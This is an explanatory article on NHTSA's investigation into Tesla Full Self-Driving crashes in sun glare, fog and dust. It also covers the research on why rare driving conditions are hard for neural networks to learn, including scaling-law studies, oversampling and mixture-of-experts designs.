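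A driver could have responded to the slowing traffic and the waving pedestrian without seeing the blocked lane. So could a planner that treats those signs as reasons to brake. But the signs are much easier to notice in a video when the viewer knows how it ends, and the published descriptions don't give the time between the first sign and the impact.

It is less clear what FSD did. Carscoops notes that neither the police report nor the driver's statement mentions FSD or any other driver assistance. NHTSA lists FSD as engaged in the crash, based on a report from Tesla. For its current investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds beforehand until the crash ended, so the driver may have taken over and made the last swerve himself. NHTSA has not said publicly whether the driver or FSD was steering, whether the car braked, or whether it displayed a warning.

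Tesla was late in reporting this crash to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. According to NHTSA, Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. This function detects when the sensors' view is too poor and warns the driver or changes how the car drives. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not draw that conclusion. The agency has opened a separate investigation into Tesla's compliance with the reporting rules.

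Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the case ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* also reported the settlement in June 2026. A trial might have revealed what the car's software detected and when. Because the case settled, no court will rule on how to divide the fault between the driver and FSD.

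### How the NHTSA investigation grew

NHTSA starts investigating a possible defect with a Preliminary Evaluation, which it can upgrade to an Engineering Analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the Engineering Analysis as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

| | PE24031, Preliminary Evaluation | EA26002, Engineering Analysis |
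|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles with FSD | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Alleged failure | Engineering controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection does not notice reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle totals count cars that could have the defect, so the increase between the two columns doesn't show how often the defect causes a crash. Of the first four crashes, one killed Story and another involved a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the cars in the three nonfatal crashes were all Model 3s. NHTSA attributes the poor visibility to "conditions such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust" but doesn't assign a condition to each crash, so the investigation summaries don't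 show how many of the nine happened in glare.

The last row of the table shows a change in what NHTSA is investigating. The 2024 wording covered the car's whole reaction to poor visibility, but under the 2026 wording the alleged defect is the failure to notice the problem and warn the driver. If a camera couldn't make out a stopped car in the sun, but the car recognised the problem and alerted the driver early enough, that would not establish the defect.

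This also changes how much of the case concerns the driver. When the investigation opened, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, welcomed it as a change. He told the Associated Press, in a story KQED published, that NHTSA's earlier Autopilot investigation had put "the onus on the driver rather than the car". The present wording again puts the burden on the car, but only to give the driver a fair chance to take over.

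### What NHTSA found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency has not said how many cars gave no warning and how many gave a late warning.

To stop in time at 100 km/h, a driver needs an alert at least 97 metres before the obstacle, or about 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. This assumes the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 42 metres, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road and takes another 55 metres. A later alert can still reduce the speed of the impact. A driver who has stopped paying close attention will need longer than 1.5 seconds to react, and one who is looking into the same sun may not know what to brake for.

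In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar surroundings in which the system either did not detect its degraded state or did not alert the driver in time. In each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The summary's wording ties this finding to the additional crashes, though news coverage sometimes applies it to all nine. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were or whether they are among the nine.

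An engineer would want to separate the two failures in that sentence. If the software detected a car and then lost it in the glare, it could have continued to treat the lane as occupied until it had a clear view again. If it never detected the car, it had no earlier detection to use, but better sensing might help, and so might slowing down because the lane is not visible.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update it began in June 2024 "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier warning also counts as an effect, so Tesla isn't claiming that the update would have prevented three crashes. Tesla identified no likely benefit in the other six. The sample includes only crashes and leaves out occasions when the old or the new version warned a driver in time, so three out of nine isn't quite a test score, though Jalopnik treats it as one by calling it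 "a failing grade".

In the document closing its Preliminary Evaluation on 18 March 2026, NHTSA raised concerns about FSD in general. In the document opening the Engineering Analysis, issued the same day, it raised concerns about the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A search for glare crashes will miss any recording that nobody has labelled "glare", so the shortage of labels hampers crash investigation as well as training.

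The agency has been looking at more crashes than the nine. When it opened the Engineering Analysis, it listed six recent, possibly related incidents that it still had to analyse. It had already asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in a request dated 2 December 2025, and on 8 in a request dated 3 March 2026. Both requests appear in Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which asked the agency to withhold marked parts of the company's answers. The 30 incidents did not necessarily involve lost visibility, since NHTSA may have requested the data to rule incidents out.

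### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is the most detailed public indication of what the agency suspects, although the requests are not findings.

Request 4 concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the Preliminary Evaluation. NHTSA wants all communications about it, the technical reports and test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to design changes. Electrek concludes, largely from the title, that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar catches situations that cameras miss, and that it could show Tesla knew of a safety gap. NHTSA, which has the document, says more cautiously that it appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a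 camera-only system. That apparent relevance is reason enough to request the supporting material, but it does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

In Request 14, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Without a chime, a driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss the yellow alert, even while watching the road. The change may be defensible, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. It cannot have contributed to the Arizona crash, which happened in 2023, and there is no public information on whether it contributed to any later crash.

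In Request 16, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. For each update, it asks how many real cases the system caught, how many it missed, and how many false alarms it gave. A less sensitive detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases in which the cameras really cannot see. If missed cases rose as false alarms fell, that would be an obvious explanation for the lack of warnings in the crashes.

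Several other requests would produce numbers that engineers outside Tesla have never had:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight;
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from then to the alert;
- the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise at all;
- the size of the datasets behind two versions of the function, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many of their examples contain fog, glare or dust;
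- for each crash, the software version, the number and type of alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact.

The dataset counts are the most direct evidence of whether scarce data explains why the older detector gave no alerts in low sun. That failure would be unsurprising if the detector trained on very few examples of low sun. If it trained on many, the cause must be something else, perhaps the camera, the labels or the alert threshold.

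NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One Tesla post claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In a third, Tesla wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". A large fleet passes more rare events than a small one, but a car can pass such an event without anyone finding the recording, labelling it or training on it. The labelling limits that Tesla described to NHTSA show that this happens even with crashes.

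These statements are part of a defect investigation because the system relies on a driver who knows when to take over. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A year earlier, in a 2025 email, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised a similar concern about a feature that recommends FSD to drivers the car presumes to be drowsy. She objected that it could encourage people to use the system when they may not be able to supervise it.

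### Tesla's response

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. It could ask for an extension but still had to submit whatever it had by then. Not responding fully can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. No answer appears to be public, but Tesla may have given one, since it can request confidential treatment and has done so before. Digital Trends, writing after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation and mentions no recall or closure.

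Tesla executives said on an April 2026 earnings call that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues and was still working with NHTSA, Transport Topics reports. The change would be a meaningful step if the new cameras saturate less easily or are less affected by stray light. The article doesn't specify how many vehicles were changed or what the change achieved. Tesla's other stated remedy for glare, "direct photon-counting", appears to have no public independent test yet.

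Tesla's main defence is that FSD doesn't drive the car by itself, and the company has repeatedly said that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This is a fair description of a Level 2 system. It also makes practical sense in the Arizona case, because a supervising driver who can't see the road has a reason to slow down whatever the software is doing. The defence is weaker where the driver can see better than the camera. A driver who lowers the visor and sees the road reasonably well may not know that the camera beside the mirror is blinded unless the car warns them.

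Tesla also argues that the system saves lives overall. When it recalled its driver-assistance software over safeguards against misuse, it said in a statement quoted by Carscoops that, given the data, it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer such systems to more people. If FSD prevents many ordinary crashes, a recall that made drivers stop using it could do harm, and regulators should take that possibility seriously.

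In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation and calls Tesla's safety analysis weak and misleading. The signatories asked whether the agency had ever checked the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, and whether it had obtained the mileage and crash definitions behind them. They also asked about Tesla's use of a five-second window for crashes that follow disengagement. NHTSA uses a 15-second window in its current investigation, so it would include a crash ten seconds after a driver switched FSD off, while Tesla's window would exclude it.

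Even an accurate average crash rate would not show whether FSD is safe in glare. As an invented example, if human drivers crash once per million miles in good visibility and three times per million in glare, and glare makes up 1 per cent of all miles, their overall rate is 1.02 crashes per million miles. If FSD halves the rate in good visibility but triples it in glare, to nine, its overall rate is 0.585, which is still 43 per cent lower than the human rate. Tesla's average could therefore be correct even if NHTSA is right about the defect.

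### Earlier crashes and other fleets

The first known death of a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, involved bright light. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a tractor-trailer turned across a divided highway in front of a Model S. The trailer was white and the sky behind it was bright. The car did not brake, passed under the trailer and struck it with its windscreen. Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving* reports that 70,000 cars had Autopilot at the time.

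The Model S in this crash had radar as well as a camera, although the crash is often cited as a failure of camera vision. Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot 'Blind Spot'*, explains that a radar unit in the nose was the car's main sensor for obstacles ahead, while the camera mostly handled lanes and speed signs. Tesla attributed the failure partly to the trailer's height and its position across the road. Morris compares the crash with one in Utah, in which an unoccupied Model S moving slowly under its "Summon" feature drove into the overhanging end of a trailer. In both crashes, the obstacle was above the area that the nose radar covered best.

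The Williston crash shows that radar alone might not have prevented the recent crashes. Radar can work perfectly in bright light and still miss an object because of the object's height, though newer radars that measure height should do better. There was also early evidence that the driver had been watching a film. Autopilot depended on him to notice what its sensors missed, as FSD still depends on its drivers.

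Tesla's systems have also repeatedly had trouble with stationary vehicles in better visibility. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, many of which had their warning lights flashing. It ended the investigation in 2024 after finding 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to an Associated Press story published by KQED. Those figures cover all the Autopilot crashes NHTSA identified, not just those in glare or fog. They do suggest that stopped cars are difficult for the system even without glare, and that glare adds to the difficulty.

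Some recent reports have much less evidence behind them. Digital Trends relays a driver's account that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was moving through it, and that he swerved at the last moment. The same article reports the crash of 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, shortly before midnight and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part, so it is too early to count this as a visibility crash, although flares and emergency lights can make it hard for a camera to see at night.

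EA26002 concerns whether FSD warns the driver in time, but Tesla's Cybercab has no driver to warn. NHTSA's separate inquiry into the Cybercab, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, examines how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, not how it performs in glare or fog.

The Tesla cases are also weak evidence about other companies' driverless cars, nearly all of which carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. EA26002 covers only Tesla, so it has no comparison group to show whether cars with more sensors crash less often in the same light. Extra sensors don't guarantee safety. Carscoops points out that Cruise, a robotaxi company that shut down after crashes, had both lidar and radar on its cars.

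### What the crash reports cannot show

Nine crashes could be a low number or an alarming one, depending on how many miles FSD has driven in reduced visibility, and no public source gives that figure. Nine crashes would be one per 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, and one per 111 million if it had driven a billion. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, which would show how much people use FSD but not how much of that use was in glare, fog or dust. The requested data also starts in July 2024, after the Arizona crash.

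Tesla could probably estimate the missing mileage. It could use a car's position, its direction and the time of day to work out whether the car was facing the sun, and weather records show where fog was likely. Dust would be harder, because weather records don't include the plume behind a truck. Even with a perfect mileage figure, nine crashes would give only a rough rate. If the crashes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance would be about 4 to 17 crashes.

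The count of nine crashes may omit some because of Tesla's labelling limits, and others may be in the public data in a form that outsiders can't use. For example, Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the software version for a fatal crash in April 2025, in which a Tesla left an interstate at 73 mph, so readers can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was steering. The investigation also selects cases in which something went wrong, so it would not include any occasions when FSD warned a driver about fog and the driver took over, however many there were.

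It is also unknown how people would have driven the same cars in the same light. In Arizona, glare contributed to a collision before the Tesla arrived, and the Tesla's own driver could not see the stopped cars in time, so the crash doesn't show that FSD handles glare worse than a person does. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of attentive human drivers in similar cars, on similar roads, with the sun at a similar height. Even without crash rates, the nine crashes support the narrower conclusion that FSD was in use in conditions that blinded its cameras and, by NHTSA's account, either did not detect this or warned the driver too late.

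## Why few examples make learning hard

Combinations of rare conditions are far rarer than each condition alone. The illustrative rates used earlier were one minute in 100 for blinding sun and one in 1,000 for a blocked lane. If the two are independent, they coincide in one minute in 100,000. If one stopped vehicle in 50 is an unlit flatbed trailer, a car encounters such a trailer in glare in one minute in five million, or about once in 83,000 hours.

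In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based driving model at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of recordings (about 490,000 minutes). At the invented rates above, that collection would contain about five minutes with a stopped vehicle in glare, and probably none with a trailer. Glare might make a stopped vehicle more likely by causing crashes. If it made one five times as likely, the collection would contain 25 such minutes, only 0.005 per cent of the total.

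Unusual conditions can also occur together. Twenty of them form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a team that collects examples of each condition separately will still lack examples of most combinations.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem and formulated it mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They published a revised version in 2024 as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that learning is hard because the important events are very rare and a great many variables describe each one, not because of the shape of the distribution, which engineers usually call the "long tail".

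Their argument concerns the gradient, which training uses to decide how to adjust the network. For each adjustable number in the network, the gradient gives the direction in which to change it and how strongly the change would affect the score. Write Y for the gradient that a single training example produces for one of these numbers. The true gradient μ is the average of Y over all driving. Nobody can compute that average, so training estimates it at every step from a batch of n examples:

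μ ≈ (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Now divide all examples into a rare, safety-critical set B, which makes up a share ρ of the data, and a common set A, which contains everything else. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that uses B alone, by setting Y to zero for every example from A. They make two assumptions:

- Common examples contribute nothing on average. Their individual gradients may be large, but they cancel out.
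- Gradient size does not depend on rarity. The average of Y² is the same in B as in the data as a whole.

Under the first assumption, both estimates are correct on average. They differ in variance, which measures how far an estimate scatters around the true value. For a single example, the variance using B alone is ρ·E[Y²] − μ², where E[Y²] is the average of Y². The variance using all data is E[Y²] − μ². Since ρ is less than 1, it follows that

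variance using all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using B alone

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, or one critical example in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger when training uses all the data. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is at least a thousand times larger. The variance ratio grows as 1/ρ. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

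In a made-up case, one example in a million is rare. Every rare example has a gradient of +1, and every common example has a gradient of +1 or −1 at random, so the true average gradient is 0.000001. The average of n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so it takes a trillion examples to make the error as small as the gradient. If training reduces the gradients of the common examples to zero, a million examples are enough.

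On average, only one in a million examples comes from B. Using only examples from B removes the noise of the common data, but someone still has to collect about a million examples to get one from B, and then recognise it.

### Do the two assumptions hold?

Early in training, a network learns from ordinary driving what lanes, cars and brake lights look like, so it is wrong to assume that common examples contribute nothing at this stage. The assumption becomes more plausible later, once the network handles ordinary driving well and the remaining gradients largely cancel.

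Common examples can teach a network to treat a blocked lane as open. Suppose the lane is open in 999 of 1,000 similar glare images and blocked by a car in the other one. If the glare completely hides that car, the network will estimate about a 0.1 per cent chance that the lane is blocked. That estimate matches the actual frequency, but the self-driving car may still drive on at full speed.

The equal-size assumption, by contrast, can overstate the variance ratio. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for early training, when a network's random starting values determine most of the gradient. Later, gradients shrink for the common examples that the network gets right but stay large for the rare ones it still gets wrong. If the gradients in B are typically ten times as large as the others, the variance ratio for ρ = 10⁻⁶ falls from a million to about 10,000. If they are a thousand times as large, it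 falls to about two.

Each assumption is therefore most plausible at the stage of training when the other is least plausible, so the million-fold figure is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, which is fair, since a ratio of 10,000 would still be a serious handicap. Their 2022 claim that rarity is the "root cause" of the safety problem goes further than the theorem, which covers noise in the gradient but not a saturated camera, a wrong label or a network that memorises its few rare examples.

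Both assumptions nearly hold in a related task, in which simulated traffic learns to create dangerous situations for a car under test. The traffic learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, reports that the university's researchers sped up testing by thousands of times by removing the information that was not safety-critical. That success supports the mechanism, but a network that has to drive also needs the common data.

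B is also hard to define. Liu and Feng warn against filling it only with crashes, because the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. The early part of a crash recording may not belong in B if nothing dangerous had happened yet.

Liu and Feng also point out that the curse of rarity gets worse as systems improve, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from. Errors that matter only when repeated are rarer still. A car that misidentifies an object in one camera frame usually recovers in the next, but the same mistake over many consecutive frames can cause a crash. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that in safety-critical perception, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

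### Does a large fleet solve the problem?

The obvious response to having few examples is to collect more data. In the post that NHTSA questioned, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, an event that occurs once in 100 million miles would happen about twice a day, or 750 times a year, and one that occurs once in 10 billion miles would happen about every seven weeks.

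Tesla's advantage in miles driven is a strong reply to the simplest version of the scarcity argument. By contrast, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study led by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), used 5.6 million miles of recorded driving. A dataset of that size has roughly a one in eighteen chance of containing an event that happens once every 100 million miles.

The events then have to reach the training set. Cars cannot upload everything they record, so onboard software has to choose what to send. If it wrongly flagged an ordinary moment once every 1,000 miles, the fleet would send in about 206,000 false alarms a day along with the two real events. The labelling limits Tesla reported to NHTSA affected even crashes, which are easier to notice than near misses.

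Tesla's "shadow mode" is one way to choose recordings. Software compares the driver's actions with what the automated system would have done and flags the differences. Liu and Feng note that Tesla has published no details of how well this works. The method can miss failures in glare. If the sun blinds both the driver and the camera, neither the driver nor the system brakes, so the software finds no difference to flag. A crash would still flag the recording, but a near miss would not.

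Even when engineers find a recording of a rare event, it may not show the right action. An end-to-end model normally learns to copy the human driver's path, and in the Arizona crash that path led into a parked car. Engineers can replace it with a better path, but they have to decide what the driver should have done. Braking as soon as the parked car appears may be too late. The right action could be to slow down when the glare begins. Many drivers don't do this, so even recordings that end safely may teach the model to keep its speed.

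Labels for perception are easier to produce, because later frames show what was there. Once the glare clears and the stopped car is visible, software can work out where the car was in the earlier frames. This works well for frames that contain a faint trace of the car. If the car's pixels are fully saturated, though, the network can learn only how often a car is behind the glare, even from a thousand more examples.

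The few examples are also spread across many variations. With five types of vehicle, five sun heights, five road layouts and five degrees of dirt on the windscreen, "stopped vehicle in glare" has 625 versions. Tesla's 750 events a year would provide, on average, about one example of each. A network doesn't need to see every version, since it can apply much of what it learns from one to another. Studies of how driving models improve with data partly show how much it can carry over.

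### How driving models improve with more data

In many areas of machine learning, error falls as a power of the amount of data, D: error = a·D⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage but requires twice as much new data as the doubling before.

Driving studies measure error in two ways. Open-loop tests compare the path the model proposes with the path the human took in a recording. In closed-loop simulation, the scene responds to what the driving system does, so a small steering error changes what the system sees next. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures, as the NVIDIA and Waymo teams do, and uses recordings collected with the carmaker Li Auto. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues,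 2026) also examines the inside of the trained networks.

| Study | Training data | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million clips, over 30,000 hours in all | Error falls about 12 per cent per doubling | Safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 clips |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | A further 5 per cent cut would take about 273,000 more hours | No gain beyond 256 hours |
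| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Loss follows a power law in computing effort | Keeps improving |
| Jeon and colleagues | Up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes | Not the main focus | Copying model levels off near 20,000 scenes |

In the NVIDIA figures, the data needed grows much faster than the improvement it brings. Starting from 8,192 hours of data, Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving the predicted end position by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, and improving it by 3 per cent about 29,000. They add that their estimates have tended to be optimistic. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, so some of what looks like a shortage of data is a shortage of network capacity.

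A training set can cover broad categories of conditions well and still contain few examples of rare combinations. Naumann and colleagues matched every training set to the mix of conditions in real driving, with 7 per cent recorded at twilight and 5 per cent on snow or ice. None of those conditions is rare, but because the mix stays the same as the collection grows, a rare combination keeps its tiny share.

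The closed-loop results disagree partly because the set-ups differ. Naumann and colleagues tested only two motorway scenes with little traffic, in a simulator whose images differ from real ones. They suspect that copying human drivers is also part of the cause, because a small error takes the car to a position that the human drivers never reached, where the network has no example to follow.

The Waymo team had over fifty times as much data, so its study is the best evidence here that more data improves driving decisions. The study doesn't test whether more data helps a car see through glare, because its model received a prepared list of road users, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images.

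Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model. They suggest that driving needs relatively more data because uncommon kinds of driving appear so rarely in the data. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

For a team with a limited budget, the most useful result comes from Zheng and colleagues, who picked two manoeuvres that their model handled badly, both apparently involving moves between main roads and side roads. When they doubled the number of examples of these manoeuvres without enlarging the training set, the error on them fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent. Quadrupling the examples cut it by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent. They estimate from a fitted curve that doubling the entire collection of 2 million clips would reduce the average error by about 12 per cent. Adding only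 hundreds or thousands of targeted clips achieved a similar reduction on the two manoeuvres.

Those results were open-loop, and the manoeuvres, though uncommon, still occurred often enough for the team to double the number of examples. A team with six recordings of a stopped car in glare can't assume that twelve would bring the same gain.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether better scores mean that a network understands the traffic around it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal activity where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. More data helped the networks ignore distant, irrelevant vehicles, but helped much less with picking out the one vehicle that mattered. In near-collisions, the correct prediction often formed too late to be useful.

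In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed surrounding vehicles at random, which should make driving easier. The models drove worse, which suggests that they had partly learned to use other cars as cues instead of predicting their movements. When the team corrected the wrong predictions inside the network, its internal plan shifted towards a safer path. Late recognition of the critical vehicle therefore appears to be a separate bottleneck, at least in these models, that average scores had not revealed.

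A network may learn more from each recording if the training signal carries more information. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) adds a world model, which learns to generate what the sensors would record next, given a scene and an action. The network then learns from whole images as well as from the driver's path, and the paper argues that this increases the benefit of additional data. This training should help a network learn how glare moves across a windscreen, but it can't supply a combination of conditions that no recording contains.

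### Oversampling and weighting, and why they cause needless braking

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means showing the network rare examples more often. Suppose a team has 20 recordings of a stopped car in glare among 20 million clips and wants them to make up 1 per cent of training. Each of the 20 would have to appear about 10,000 times as often as a common clip, and the network would probably memorise the particular cars, roads and skies in those recordings. The team could discard common clips instead, which would avoid the repetition but lose data on ordinary driving.

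Loss weighting keeps the mix of training examples the same but multiplies the penalty for mistakes on rare ones. On average it has the same effect as oversampling, but the effect is concentrated in the few batches that contain a rare example. With a weight of 10,000, one rare clip in a batch of 1,000 counts ten times as much as the other 999 together, and may push the network sharply in one direction. Engineers usually limit the weights to prevent this, which also limits the benefit.

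Both methods also distort the network's sense of how often things happen. Take the 1,000 glare images again, with a stopped car hidden in one of them and nothing to distinguish that image from the rest. Trained on the natural mix, the network estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that the lane is blocked. If the team gives the rare image a weight of w, the estimate becomes

w / (w + 999)

A weight of 100 raises it to about 9 per cent, and a weight of 1,000 to about 50 per cent. The images contain no more information, but the network behaves as though stopped cars were common.

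Suppose the car brakes hard whenever the estimate exceeds 1 per cent. With a weight of 100, it would brake in all 1,000 glare scenes, once for a real car and 999 times needlessly. If a crash does 100 times as much harm as a needless hard stop, the braking causes about ten times as much harm as it prevents. Some of the needless stops could cause rear-end collisions, and drivers who experience many of them may switch the system off. Efforts to reduce false braking can then make the system less sensitive to real hazards, a trade-off that NHTSA has asked Tesla to document.

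Engineers who know the weight can apply a standard correction that converts the estimate back to the natural frequency, which here returns it to 0.1 per cent. The planner can then weigh that probability against the drawbacks of each action. Hard braking isn't worthwhile at 0.1 per cent in this example, but easing off the accelerator may be, because it has few drawbacks and gives the car more time.

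Extra weight on rare images helps much more when those images contain a clue to the hazard, such as a faint outline that the network has ignored because it rarely mattered. The network then learns to use the outline, and the car brakes only for images that contain something like it. Before raising the weight, a team should check whether a person or another sensor can find the hazard in the recording.

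### Giving rare cases their own part of the network

Common examples can also overwrite what a network has learned from rare ones, because all of them adjust the same internal numbers. A mixture of experts reduces this interference. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given scene. In principle, one expert can specialise in an unusual kind of traffic while the others keep improving on ordinary driving.

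*Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests such a design, WM-MoE, which predicts where other road users will go. The researchers assembled the test set, nuScenes-corner, from difficult scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. From scenes in which two road users would have collided in less than two seconds had they continued as they were, they chose 1,120 turns, 984 congested scenes, 832 cases of abrupt braking and 456 of sudden acceleration.

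Each model predicted five possible paths for a vehicle. The figures below are the average distance in metres between the real path and the closest of the five, so lower is better.

| Situation | Best competing model | WM-MoE without experts | WM-MoE with four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 1.40 | 1.86 | 1.38 |
| Congestion | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Abrupt braking | 1.10 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Sudden acceleration | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.03 |

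The experts made a large difference in this design, but the size of that difference is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives different, lower errors for the version without experts, including 1.73 for turning and 1.33 for braking. Five or six experts did slightly worse than four, so the gain doesn't come simply from a bigger network. The lead over competing models is small. Liao and colleagues claim an advantage of at least 5.7 per cent on this measure, but their figures give about 1 per cent for turning and 5 per cent for braking.

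They also varied the balance of the training data. One training set contained 46,345 common scenes and no corner cases. The other four each contained the same 3,192 corner cases, but the number of common scenes fell in steps from 46,345 to 1,000. They tested the models on 250 scenes, 50 from each of the four difficult situations and 50 common ones. WM-MoE and two competing models all did better on the difficult scenes as the balance improved. WM-MoE had the lowest error throughout, and its lead was greatest when the training data were most unbalanced.

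This result is encouraging for moderate imbalance. The scarcest category, sudden acceleration, still made up 0.8 per cent of the full training set, about 8,000 times the share in Liu and Feng's one-in-a-million example. The corner cases were also unusual movements that the sensors had recorded well, and no part of the experiment involved glare or fog.

This approach is harder to use when glare blinds the camera, because the router has to recognise the glare before it can select the right expert. If it classifies the scene as an ordinary bright evening, it will favour the experts for that condition. A router that also receives the sun's position or a measure of image quality could do better. An expert for glare would still need enough examples to learn from, since splitting a network into parts doesn't create data.

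### Borrowing knowledge from outside driving

Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. Most have never practised spotting a stopped car in sun glare, but they manage because they already know a great deal about light, objects and other people. Training on very large collections of images and text gives vision-language models similar background knowledge, so they may recognise a bear or an overturned trailer that no driving dataset contains. In the Arizona crash, such a model might have connected the bystander's waving with danger ahead.

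A car that borrows knowledge from a language model would still depend on the same saturated camera image. These models also sometimes report things that are not there, a fault known as hallucination, and a hallucinated obstacle would make the car stop needlessly. Liu and Feng cite research showing that language models struggle with facts that appear rarely in their training text, so borrowing their knowledge may only move the scarcity to a larger dataset.

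Larger language models also take longer to run. Liao and colleagues built the small, older language model GPT-2 into WM-MoE, and removing the language component raised the turning error from 1.38 to 1.68 metres. When they replaced GPT-2 with Vicuna, which is more than 100 times larger, the average error in the four difficult situations fell by only about 1 per cent, while the language model's processing time rose from about 6 to 164 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. A car at 100 km/h travels about 4.5 metres in 164 milliseconds.

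If the benefit came mainly from knowledge of the world, the much larger model should have helped more. GPT-2 may instead have helped because it could already process sequences. However, the language model received paths and positions rather than photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a vision-language model would recognise a strange object on the road.

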